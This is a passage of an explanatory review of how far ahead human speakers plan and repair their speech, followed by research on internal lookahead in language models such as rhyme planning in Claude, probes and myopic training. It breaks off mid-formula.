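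In a later study by Klaus and colleagues, people who had to remember verbal material still started choosing both nouns before they spoke, but no longer prepared the sounds of the second noun. Remembering visual material didn't have this effect. So a second task doesn't necessarily make speakers plan less at every stage, and its effect seems to depend on whether it competes with speaking for the same resources.

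### Second languages and other grammars

Speaking is harder in a second language, and this can affect how far ahead people plan. Konopka, Meyer and Forest reported in 2018 that Dutch speakers tended to outline more of the message before finding words when they spoke English, whereas in Dutch they worked more from one concept to the next. Their planning in English became more like their planning in Dutch as they got used to the task, and the two were also more alike in speakers with better English. Greater skill therefore went with less advance planning, at least of the message.

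Frinsel and Hartsuiker asked 36 Dutch-speaking students in Belgium to describe moving pictures in Dutch and English. The students started sentences like "A bag and a rabbit jump next to an ax" about 70 milliseconds later than sentences like "A bag jumps next to a rabbit and an ax". The delay was about the same in both languages, so in both they seemed to plan the first phrase before speaking.

However, they started sooner in English, after 1,144 milliseconds against 1,213 in Dutch, and then spoke more slowly. The first noun lasted 405 milliseconds in English and 353 in Dutch. By the second noun of a two-noun phrase, the head start had gone. Frinsel and Hartsuiker suggest that the students began the phrase before its sounds were fully ready and stretched the words to gain time. Comparing the length of different words across languages is risky, even though the researchers matched the names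 for number of syllables, so a comparison within English is more convincing. The students took about 24 milliseconds longer to say *bag* when a longer phrase came later in the sentence. This difference was largest in students whose English was weaker, and it did not appear in Dutch.

Grammar might also affect how far ahead people plan. In *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Individual Differences in Speech Planning*, Swets, Fuchs and colleagues (2021) tested about 30 native speakers each of English, German and French. The speakers told a partner where to move objects, such as a four-legged cat below a train and a three-legged cat above it. Speakers who didn't notice the second cat in time might start with just "The cat" instead of "The four-legged cat". French speakers normally put such a description after the noun, so they can leave it until later, while English and German speakers can put it before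 or after.

When there were two cats, French speakers started speaking after about 2.2 seconds, English speakers after 2.9 and German speakers after 3.3. French speakers then paused about four times per sentence, compared with three times for English speakers and between two and three for German speakers. Swets and colleagues conclude that the French speakers did more of their planning while talking. The French speakers described the first cat fluently in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 68 per cent for English speakers and 70 per cent for German speakers, but this difference wasn't reliable.

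Their most direct measure of looking ahead gives less clear evidence, since speakers of all three languages spent about a fifth of the time before speaking looking at the last object. French speakers also paused more often when there was only one cat and so nothing to distinguish, which means the position of the description can't be the whole explanation. English speakers started later rather than sooner when they chose to put the description after the noun, as in "the cat with four legs". The three groups were tested in different laboratories, and Swets and colleagues warn against concluding that French speakers generally plan less.

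They also looked for differences between individual speakers. French speakers who did better on a test of mental speed started speaking sooner and looked ahead less, but speed made no reliable difference in the other two languages. An earlier finding that English speakers with better working memory look further ahead did not replicate, although the results pointed in the same direction.

### Descriptions longer than a sentence

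Tachihara, Barker and colleagues (2025) propose in *Planning to be incremental* that speakers with a lot to describe sort it into groups, start on one group, and plan the next when they get to it. This falls between deciding on the order of everything first and mentioning whatever comes to mind next.

Grouping objects before ordering them would save a speaker a great deal of work. Twenty objects can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. If the speaker sorts them into four groups of five, there are 4! = 24 orders for the groups and 5! = 120 for the objects within each group. Choosing each of these orders separately leaves only 24 + 4 × 120 = 504 possibilities to compare. No speaker literally compares every possibility, but the calculation illustrates how much grouping simplifies the choice.

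In one study, 30 students described 30 indoor and outdoor scenes for 30 seconds each. A computer program had sorted the objects in each scene into groups in different ways, such as by position or by meaning, using only the picture and the objects' names. Students took longer to get from one object to the next when the two belonged to different groups. They also paused longer and said "um" or "uh" more often at these points, although the researchers had not planned these two analyses in advance.

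Speakers tended to mention objects with related meanings close together, even when the objects were far apart in the picture. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the real times of mention with random ones, so their method of analysis hadn't created it.

The pauses suggest that people do some planning between groups, but they don't show that people have a rough order for the groups from the start. A student who has finished with the table may pause just to look for something else to mention. In half of the descriptions, students made a general remark such as "This is a kitchen", often at the beginning. Like "The answer is", such a remark is easy to say while the speaker is still working out the rest.

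### Preparing a reply while listening

Conversation puts speakers under time pressure. Corps (2023), in *What do we know about the mechanisms of response planning in dialog?*, reviews a study of answers to yes/no questions in ten languages. The average gap before the answer ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish, but in every language the most common gap was 200 milliseconds or less. *Human turn-taking development* cites a more recent study of 24 languages that found an average gap of only 59 milliseconds between turns. Since people need about 600 milliseconds to prepare even one word, they must often start preparing a reply before the other person has finished. If they wait, the late reply can sound reluctant.

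Levinson and Torreira proposed an explanation in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (2015). They suggest that listeners start preparing a reply as soon as they understand the gist of what the other person is saying, then hold it back until they hear signs that the other person is about to stop.

Experiments confirm that people can start planning an answer before the question ends. Bögels, Magyari and Levinson asked quiz questions in which the clue came either early, as in "Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?", or at the end, as in "Which character from the famous movies is also called 007?" People answered 640 milliseconds after the question ended when the clue came early, and 950 milliseconds after when it came late. Their brain activity also changed about half a second after the clue. That change may not come from planning,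 though, because a later study found a similar one when people were waiting for a signal to speak.

Simple answers can be as fast in the laboratory as in conversation. In another experiment that Corps describes, people looked at four objects while hearing questions such as "Do you have a green sweater?" If all the objects were the same colour, they knew the answer as soon as they heard *green*, and they replied after 215 milliseconds on average. If the colours differed, they had to wait for *sweater* and took 297 milliseconds. People can also answer faster by guessing how a question will end. They took 379 milliseconds to answer questions with a predictable ending, such as "Are dogs your favorite animal?", and 536 milliseconds to answer less predictable ones.

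But people gain less from an early start than they could. In the quiz, the early clue came about 1,700 milliseconds before the late one, yet people answered only about 300 milliseconds sooner. People normally wait for a question to end before answering it, and even with a reply fully prepared, they would still have taken about 200 milliseconds. The most they could have gained was therefore about 750 milliseconds, and they gained less than half of that. Corps describes the other 1,400 milliseconds of the head start as lost, which overstates the loss because much of that time could not have been saved.

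The likely reason is that listening and planning compete for attention. In a later version of the quiz, some questions contained an unexpected word. The people who answered fastest showed a weaker brain response to it, which suggests that they were listening less closely. Someone who prepares a reply early may miss something that should have changed it. Listening also interferes with planning. Dutch speakers took longer to name pictures while ignoring Dutch speech than while ignoring Chinese speech.

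### How often people really answer so fast

Corps, Knudsen and Meyer (2022), in *Overrated gaps*, argue that the average gap between speakers is a poor guide to how fast people plan their replies. They estimate that a listener needs at least 300 milliseconds to understand a remark and 600 to prepare the first word of a reply. For the reply to follow without a gap, the remark must therefore last at least 900 milliseconds, or about two or three words. They then measured how long people talked before the other person spoke, in recordings of German, Dutch and American conversations. They left out listeners' encouragements, such as "uh-huh", because these take little planning.

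In the German recordings, 48 per cent of these stretches of speech were shorter than 900 milliseconds, compared with 67 per cent in the Dutch ones. (The American stretches were longer, with a median of eight words against three in German and two in Dutch, possibly because the transcribers divided the speech differently.) Yet the next speaker typically came in almost at once. On average, Dutch speakers started 66 milliseconds after the other person had finished, and German speakers started 54 milliseconds before.

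People waited slightly longer to reply after the other person had spoken for a long stretch than after a short one. If they had used that time to prepare, they should have replied sooner after long stretches, although long remarks may also be harder to answer.

Corps and colleagues found that speakers were often continuing something they had said earlier rather than answering each other. In one of their examples, Phil is inviting Brad to lunch while Brad is still talking about somebody else, and each continues his own sentence between the other's words. Speakers were continuing their own earlier talk in 43 per cent of the German stretches of speech, 48 per cent of the Dutch and 30 per cent of the American. Only 17, 21 and 24 per cent, respectively, were direct responses to what the other person had just said. Phil already knew what he was going to say, so a short gap before he speaks doesn't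 mean that he understood Brad and composed a reply in a fifth of a second.

This is a good reason not to infer planning speed from the average gap in a conversation. It is a weaker objection to the study of ten languages, because that study measured answers to questions, and Corps accepts that people plan early in such exchanges. She and her colleagues also acknowledge that the 900-millisecond estimate is rough. It comes from laboratory tasks, and people who know each other well may be able to predict a remark before hearing it.

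*Working Together* reports a study in which people paused longer before long answers to yes/no questions than before short ones. This suggests that they had begun to plan what came after the *yes* or *no* before saying it, which would help them avoid choosing the wrong one.

Speakers under time pressure can also start with very little planned. If a woman asks a colleague what he thought of her talk, he can say "Well" almost at once and gain a little time before committing to an opinion. In the American recordings, Corps found that 58 per cent of the stretches contained a filler such as *um*, a phrase such as *you know*, a repetition or an unfinished piece of speech. Experiments on conversation usually discourage these, so they may make people plan more before speaking than they would in ordinary conversation.

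## How speakers catch and repair what they should not say

Someone who starts to speak with little prepared has to catch mistakes along the way, either in inner speech or after saying them.

### Stopping, hesitating and replacing

Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, analysed 959 repairs that people made while describing patterns of coloured dots. He found that speakers usually go through three steps. First they notice the problem and stop, generally at once, although they tend to finish a word that is itself correct. Next they hesitate, often with an *uh* if they noticed the problem quickly, or with a phrase such as *I mean*. Then they say the replacement. Its first word and the *uh* or *I mean* nearly always give the listener enough to tell which part of the sentence it replaces.

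Speakers can stop very fast. One who said "is a v-, a horizontal line" broke off after a single sound. At about fifteen speech sounds a second, one sound lasts less than a tenth of a second. People need longer than that just to press a button when they hear a tone, so this speaker can't have heard the *v*, recognised the mistake and then stopped. The speaker must have noticed *vertical* in inner speech, slightly too late to hold back its first sound.

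If speakers notice a problem a little sooner, they say nothing wrong, and the listener hears only a pause, an *uh* or a repeated word. Psycholinguists call this a covert repair. Nobody can count covert repairs accurately, because people also hesitate when they are still looking for a word. In spontaneous speech, people hesitate or break off about once every 20 words and make roughly one speech error every 1,000 words. If even one hesitation in twenty is a covert repair, speakers catch more errors before saying them than they say aloud.

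Planning further ahead should let speakers catch more errors before saying them. In Hartsuiker and Kolk's version of Levelt's theory, the time between preparing a word and saying it is longer for words later in an utterance, so speakers have more time to check those words. Someone who prepares the sounds of only one word before starting to speak has very little time to check it.

People also leave many spoken errors uncorrected. In Levelt's study, speakers repaired only 46 per cent of the colour names they got wrong. They were better at noticing problems near the end of a phrase, perhaps because planning the message takes less of their attention there.

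Listeners can correct some of the errors that speakers miss. Upadhye, Li and Futrell (2025) collected wrong words from recorded telephone conversations, along with the speakers' own repairs and the corrections other people made when editing the text. They argue that speech errors rarely make communication fail completely, because both speakers and listeners can correct them. However, a listener can correct a word only if something about it seems wrong. If a speaker calls a blue dot red, a listener who can't see the dot has no reason to doubt it.

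### Listening to oneself or detecting conflict

Theories of monitoring differ on how speakers detect an error. *Monitoring via perceptual loop* (Zarges, 2011) sorts the most influential theories into three groups, which propose that speakers check their speech within the production system, through feedback between its stages, or by listening to themselves.

Levelt's theory, in which speakers listen to both their inner and their audible speech, belongs to the last group. Dell and Oppenheim (2012), in *Insights for speech production planning from errors in inner speech*, review evidence that people make slips in inner speech much as they do aloud. They also conclude that inner speech contains less detail about pronunciation, so speakers may not notice some pronunciation errors until they hear them.

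In 2011 Nozari, Dell and Schwartz proposed that speakers detect errors in inner speech without listening to it. When a speaker wants to say *horizontal*, that word is normally much more active than *vertical*. When a slip is likely, the two are almost equally active, and this conflict can serve as a warning before the speaker has understood either word. Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, explains that in their account the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, measures the conflict. Nozari and colleagues accept that speakers may monitor their audible speech by listening, so the dispute is about inner speech.

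The types of slips people make could result from either checking inner speech or feedback from sounds to words. Sound errors produce real words more often than chance would predict. According to Nooteboom and Quené (2008), Levelt's explanation is that speakers check whether their inner speech consists of words and catch more of the slips that don't. But feedback, as in Dell's theory, could also make real words more likely to come out in the first place. Both explanations also apply to slips that resemble the intended word in meaning and sound, such as *rat* for *cat*. According to *Halting in Single Word Production*, explanations based on monitoring assume that speakers are less likely to detect an error if it resembles what they meant to say. Feedback can explain these slips because *rat* gets support from both the meaning and the sounds of *cat*.

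Evidence from aphasia is more useful. If people find their own errors by understanding their own speech, those who understand speech well should also find their errors well. But in people with aphasia, one ability can be good while the other is poor. According to *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms Is Associated With Altered Medial Frontal Negativity* (Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues, 2020), the conflict theory can explain this and the listening theory can't. A defender of the listening theory could reply that someone may understand other people well but have too little attention left to listen to themselves while speaking. Roelofs has answered the main arguments against the listening theory and still considers it viable.

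The listening theory better explains how speakers catch problems other than slips. A listener can notice that a remark is false, unclear or rude, and so can a speaker who listens to their own speech in the same way. A conflict between two words shows only that the speaker nearly said something else. Someone who picks *boring* without hesitation may have no competing word in mind, so they would need to understand the remark to see that it will hurt. Speakers may therefore use conflict between words to catch slips and comprehension to catch other problems.

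### Slips that would have been embarrassing

Motley, Camden and Baars tested in 1982 whether speakers are especially careful to catch embarrassing words. They used a technique for producing spoonerisms, slips in which two words swap their first sounds. People silently read a series of word pairs and say a pair aloud only when they get a signal. The earlier pairs set up the slip, so after reading *barred dorm* and *bought dog*, people may say *barn door* when they see *darn bore*. Other pairs become vulgar if their first sounds swap, as when *tool kits* becomes *cool tits*.

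People made fewer vulgar slips than neutral ones. Even when they correctly read the pairs that could have produced a vulgar slip, they took longer to start and showed a stronger skin response, a sign of emotional arousal. This suggests that they had formed the vulgar phrase in inner speech and stopped themselves before saying it.

Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues succeeded with 32 German students, who each had 152 chances to make a neutral slip and 152 to make a taboo one. They slipped on 0.91 per cent of the neutral trials and 0.43 per cent of the taboo ones. The researchers also recorded the students' brain activity and reported a stronger electrical response over the front of the head on taboo trials, which they interpret as a sign of greater conflict. But when they tested six electrodes separately, the difference was reliable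 at only one.

Thieffry, Olyff and colleagues (2023), in *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words*, didn't find the effect in 55 French-speaking students in Brussels. The students made 16 neutral slips and 21 taboo ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thieffry and colleagues add that Severens and colleagues also found no reliable difference in 2011.

These experiments produce so few slips that one pair of words can change the outcome. Nine of the 21 taboo slips in Brussels were the same phrase, *belle pipe* ("nice blowjob"). Without it, there would have been 12 taboo slips against 16 neutral ones. Thieffry and colleagues suggest that this slip was easy to make because *b* and *p* sound so similar. Motley told the researchers that his team had also struggled to produce slips with a computer. He suspected that the rhythmic "ka-chunk" of the machine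 that originally displayed the words was important to the method.

One result from Brussels does fit Motley's theory. The students said nothing on 30 taboo trials, compared with 7 neutral ones. They may have stopped a vulgar phrase without having a replacement ready, although all these silences came from only 12 students. But students who cared more about appearing virtuous, as measured by a questionnaire, made more taboo slips. The questionnaire wasn't very reliable in this group, but the result is a reason to doubt that wanting to avoid embarrassment is enough to prevent such slips.

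Dhooge and Hartsuiker avoided the problem of rare slips by having Dutch speakers name pictures with an irrelevant word printed on top. When 20 people had to answer so fast that they often made mistakes, they said the printed word on 21 per cent of trials if it was neutral, but on only 9 per cent if it was taboo. Another 20 people, who had to be accurate as well as quick, never said the printed word, but they took 841 milliseconds to name the picture when the word was taboo and 803 when it was neutral. Together, the fewer mistakes and slower answers suggest that speakers check more carefully when a mistake would be embarrassing. If taboo words were only more distracting, people would be expected to say them by mistake more often than neutral ones.

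This is good evidence that people can stop an offensive word before they say it, but much weaker evidence about tact in general, because the words in these experiments are offensive in almost any setting. A speaker has to think about the listener and the second half of a talk to recognise that *clear* is a risky word for the first half.

### Hearing a word one didn't say

Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) tested Dennett's idea that people partly discover what they mean by hearing themselves speak. In *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, they made people hear their own voice say the wrong word.

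In one experiment, 78 Swedish speakers took the Stroop test, in which people see colour names printed in various colours and have to name the colour of the print. The speakers heard their own voices through sound-blocking headphones. On up to four of the 250 trials, when a speaker said *grå* ("grey"), the headphones played a recording of the same person saying *grön* ("green"), or the other way round. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

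When the timing was good, with the recording 5 to 20 milliseconds behind the speaker's own word, people detected 32 per cent of the swaps. That figure includes swaps they only vaguely suspected, or mentioned only after the researchers had revealed the trick. When the timing was worse, they detected about 56 per cent.

People missed 91 swaps, and in 85 per cent of these cases they believed they had said the inserted word. In 35 cases they gave it as their answer to the question. In 15 they corrected themselves, for instance by saying "I mean grey". In another 27 they gave the word they had really said, but explained afterwards that they had been correcting a mistake. The remaining 14 cases were unclear. After ordinary trials, people reported their own word correctly 99.4 per cent of the time, so they had no trouble with the question itself.

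*Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, a companion paper, explains that this is surprising if speakers compare what they hear with what they intended, because a large mismatch should make them conclude that the word came from somewhere else. Lind and colleagues argue that speakers instead use the sound of their own voice, along with the context, to work out the meaning of what they are saying.

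The experiment shows that people can be wrong about which word they said. In 42 of the 77 cases where people accepted the inserted word, they corrected the mistake they thought they had made. Somebody who said "I mean grey" knew that grey was the right answer, so hearing *green* had changed their belief about what they had said, but apparently not their intention. Levelt's theory can explain these corrections, since the speaker compares the word with the intention and finds that they differ.

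The result is a bigger problem for the idea that speakers reliably monitor inner speech, because a speaker who had checked *grey* just before saying it should have had some reason to distrust what came through the headphones. Lind and colleagues conclude that people either can't monitor inner speech while talking aloud or give more weight to what they hear.

### Objections to the headphone experiment

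Meekings and colleagues published three objections, and Lind's team replied in Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*.

One objection was that people noticed the swaps more often than the headline figure suggests. Lind and colleagues had excluded all trials after a person first detected a swap, because that person would then be watching for more. When Meekings and colleagues included these trials, the detection rate was 73 per cent. The exclusions make sense for studying how people monitor ordinary speech, when nobody expects a trick, but they also lower the rate by leaving more trials from people who are bad at noticing swaps. The fairest figure is probably the detection rate for each person's first swap, which Lind and colleagues give in their reply. Only 38 per cent of people detected it, even though half of these first swaps were badly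 timed.

Meekings and colleagues also doubted that the recordings worked like normal feedback. People's own voices sound slightly different through headphones, and the speakers could still feel their mouths move and hear themselves through the bones of the skull. A stranger's voice might have confused them in the same way, but the experiment didn't include one. Lind and colleagues reply that their theory doesn't require the voice to be the speaker's own, and that speakers may use anyone's speech as evidence if it is plausible enough in context. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't show that the experiment measured how people normally monitor themselves.

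The last objection was that the Stroop test may leave people less attention for monitoring what they say. A person who sees the word *green* in grey print is ready to say both "green" and "grey", and suppressing one takes effort. People do repair fewer of their errors when they have a second task. Lind and colleagues answer that the test makes monitoring unusually easy, because every trial has a right answer that the speaker has just seen.

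Despite their answer, the problem remains that *green* was already in the speaker's mind, which made it a believable mistake. The two Swedish words also begin with the same two sounds. Lind and colleagues accept that people wouldn't believe they had said something absurd, such as *mat* when naming a picture of a cat. They expect swaps to work in ordinary conversation, where many words would be plausible, but this experiment didn't test that.

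### What repairs leave behind

In the recovery model of compounding errors, checking inner speech lowers the error rate and repairing audible speech raises the recovery rate. Repairs often work well for factual errors. For example, "Turn left, sorry, right" does no harm if the driver hasn't reached the junction yet.

A tactless remark is hard to repair because the listener has already heard part of it. If a man tells a colleague that her talk was "conf-, quite dense in places", she can probably guess that he was about to say *confusing*. She also learns that he didn't want her to know he thought so. He would have done better to say *confusing* kindly, or to pause before choosing a word.

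Speakers can't catch a false belief by checking their words against their message, because the words and the message will match. They also can't catch the problem with an opening such as "The first half was very clear" this way, unless they have already thought about what they will say about the second half.

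## What language models prepare before they write it

Whether a language model can avoid openings like "The first half was very clear" depends on how much the calculation behind each token accounts for later words. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for internal lookahead, information about later words that a model computes before it produces them.

### How one step can help a later one

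A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, for example, has 64. Each layer updates a list of several thousand numbers, called the internal state, at that token's position. When the model processes later tokens, it can use these states through a mechanism called attention. Each step therefore produces both the next token and a set of states that the model can use for the rest of the text.

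*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that has reached "The capital of Texas" and is about to add "is Austin". The model may work out *Austin* as soon as it reaches *Texas*, although the next word will be *is* whatever the capital. Training can encourage this even though the model only predicts the next token. When training adjusts the model to make *Austin* more probable after *is*, it also adjusts the calculation at *Texas*, because the later step uses the result of that calculation.

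A model can have *Austin* ready early without building a sentence around it. Hanna and Ameisen call it forward planning when information about a later word causes the model to produce that word, and backward planning when the information also shapes the words leading up to it. The argument from commitment is about backward planning, because it concerns whether an opening suits what follows.

### Reading, altering and comparing

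Researchers most often test for lookahead with a probe, a small model separate from the language model. They record the language model's internal state at one position in each of many texts, along with the word it produced several tokens later, and train the probe to predict that word from the state alone. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the state contains enough information to predict the later word.

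Finding information in a model's states with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could easily predict the future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which takes no planning. A probe may also work out the answer itself. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tried to read from a model's states a path that the model had not chosen, and realised that a probe could do this by identifying the chosen path and ruling it out. When Sion blocked this shortcut, the probe was right 52 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The probe may have been too weak to find the other path, so this result doesn't prove that the model ignored it.

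To learn whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and let the model continue writing. They can suppress the part of the state that seems to represent a later word, add something that represents a different word, or replace the whole state with one from another text. If the later word changes as predicted, and irrelevant changes don't have this effect, then the information at that position affects the text. Suppressing is usually better evidence than adding, because an added word might steer the model even if the model doesn't normally prepare words at that point.

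Researchers can also compare models whose training rewards preparing for later words with models whose training doesn't. This comparison can show whether preparation improves predictions on average, but not which later word a model has prepared at a given moment, or whether the text depends on that preparation.

### Preparing for later or for now

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, made such a comparison. They distinguish two reasons why an internal state might help later. In pre-caching, the model computes something that it doesn't need for the next token but will need for a later one. In breadcrumbs, what the model computes for the next token also happens to help later.

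"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" compares models trained normally with models given "myopic" training, which adjusts the calculation at each position only to improve the prediction made there. A myopic model can still read its states from earlier positions, but its training never rewards it for storing information in them for later use.

They began with an invented task that is hard without pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ that is either 0 or 1, and has to give

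yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

The answer is the current number if the switch is 0, and a sum of sines based on the previous ten numbers if it is 1. A small model can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute and store one at each position, then add them up when the switch is 1. The sine of the current number is never part of the current answer, so computing it at that position only prepares for later answers.

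The normally trained models did this. Their errors were between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic models' errors were between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The normally trained models prepared the sines even when the switch was 1 only one time in a hundred, which meant a stored sine had about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed.

The difference was much smaller for ordinary English. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 both ways (parameters are a model's adjustable settings). The average prediction error was 3.28 for the normal model and 3.40 for the myopic one, so the normal model typically gave the correct token about 13 per cent more probability. A model that could see only the latest token had an error of 5.33. The myopic model thus kept most of the benefit of the earlier text, which suggests that breadcrumbs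 matter more than pre-caching in a model of this size. In a second family of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

Even a myopic model could do some backward planning. To choose between *a* and *an*, it needs information about the word that follows, so training it only to get the article right can still lead it to work out that word. A small difference between the two kinds of training therefore doesn't mean that a model hardly looks ahead.

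### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of lookahead comes from a rhyming couplet. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a word, a sound or a topic. They used the copy to form hypotheses about which features had led to a given word, then tested these by altering the original model.

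Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could write this second line by starting with anything that made sense and finding a rhyme only at the end. Anthropic said in a summary for general readers that the researchers had guessed Claude worked without much forethought.

The researchers found that the model had prepared *rabbit* at the line break, before it wrote the first word of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, *rabbit* and *habit*. When the researchers suppressed the *rabbit* features, the model wrote a line that ended in *habit*. The *rabbit* features had also helped to produce the word *like*, several words before the rhyme, so the model was planning backward from the ending.

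Lindsey and colleagues then added features for *rabbit* or *green* at the line break in 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases, and often changed the rest of the line to fit. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With *green* added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. In the carrot couplet, adding *green* had an effect only when it was added at the line break.

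The 70 per cent measures how often adding a word succeeds, not how often the model chooses one in advance by itself. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed some or the model doesn't always plan. They also say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the texts they try.

Anthropic later repeated the test on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe an internal state in English and another to turn the description back into a state. At the line break in the carrot couplet, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced *rabbit* with *mouse*, *habit* with *house* and *carrots* with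 *cheese* in the description. They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into states and used the difference between them to alter the model. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

This worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The descriptions contain invented details, so they aren't reliable evidence by themselves. But the altered couplets show that the larger model's choice of ending also depends on its state at the line break.

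### The same test on other models

Some models can finish the couplet without planning it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) counted a model as planning only if part of its state pointed to a later word and suppressing that part changed the next token, removed the later word and changed something in between. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, which added "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

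Nothing in the model met the conditions for planning. Features for the rhyme's sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", seemed to combine at the end of the line to produce *habit*. The line rhymes and makes sense, so a reader couldn't have told from the words that the model had improvised it.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found signs of planning in all 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between a model's states after first lines with one rhyme and after first lines with another, then added this difference at a single position. Most models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. The words before the rhyme changed too. After a line ending in *wing*, one model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered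 it towards rhymes with *light*, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether the wording of the second line led up to the rhyme, researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model complete the second line again. All the models produced a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line to rhyme with.

In most of these models, however, the alteration worked well only at the last word of the first line. Changing the state there may make the model continue as if the first line had ended in a different word. Any model that rhymes has to use the end of the first line, so this result doesn't show that the model has chosen its own rhyme in advance.

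In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this directly in three model families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. They then swapped in states from a text with a different first rhyme, such as *fear* instead of *fright*. The table shows how often the second line took on the other text's rhyme when they swapped the states in all layers at one position.

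| Model | Swap at the last word of the first line | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could detect information about the rhyme in the Qwen and Llama models at the line break, but the models made almost no use of it there. This is the clearest demonstration that a successful probe isn't evidence of planning. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as the larger Gemma. Each figure comes from only five pairs of texts, so the 67 per cent is approximate, but the contrast is too large for the small sample to matter.

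Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B mostly to five attention heads, small components that copy information from one position to another. These heads copied the rhyme from the last word to the line break. The test counted any word with the new rhyme, so it doesn't show whether Gemma had already picked a particular word, as Claude seems to have done with *rabbit*.

Hanna and Ameisen's study suggests how the other models rhyme. They examined Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones usually began the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, features that mark the approaching end caused the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. Altering the rhyme features changed the ending in up to 40 per cent of couplets, but the new wording suited the new rhyme no better than the old wording did.

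That conflicts with what Maar and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model towards the new rhyme when they compared the two wordings, which could have hidden a small effect of the wording itself. Maar and colleagues removed everything except the wording. Together the results suggest that the rhyme has a small influence on the line as most of these models write it, but that they seldom choose a word at the start and build the line around it.

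### Words that depend on the next word

Backward planning is easier to find over shorter distances. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen models complete texts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural ending is "an accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote *an* in more than 80 per cent of cases that required it, while the smallest models always wrote *a*.

In the larger models, features for *accountant* were active before the article. Suppressing them made *an* less likely. Strengthening them fivefold corrected many cases in which a model would have written *a*, while strengthening random features didn't help. Maar and colleagues found a similar effect on the article in all 23 of their models when they altered the model's state at the end of a question. English speakers also have to look ahead to choose between *a* and *an*.

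The smaller models' mistakes show how committing to a word can cause errors even when the model can work out the answer. Given a sum about dogs, some wrote the equivalent of "there are 1 dog". They got the number right, but it hadn't influenced their choice of verb.

Models show similar planning over slightly longer distances when they write computer code. Nainani and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B on 60 simple programming tasks. In one, the program had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each, which code usually labels 1 because programmers count from 0. The model wrote a comma after the list's name because it was preparing an instruction that included the 1, which came eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the features for *1*, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. But on similar tasks the model improvised, and it could switch between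 planning and improvising from one token to the next.

### How far ahead models look

In ordinary text, models seem to have little information about the exact words more than a few tokens ahead. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict tokens at various distances in continuations of general text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than guessing from how common each word is. In the couplets, the rhyme also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but the probes predicted it far better. Models therefore appear to hold more information about a distant word when something in the text calls for it.

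A probe for exact tokens could miss vaguer information, such as the topic of the next paragraph. Hanna and Ameisen describe studies in which researchers read a paragraph's topic, or general properties of a whole story, from the model's states before it began writing the text. Such information would be the closest equivalent to a speaker's message. But the researchers only read the information, so Hanna and Ameisen don't accept these results as evidence of planning.

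Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes for particular words altogether. They compressed groups of internal states into a small set of codes and measured how much the code for the states before the output revealed about the code for the states during it. Their measure is mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

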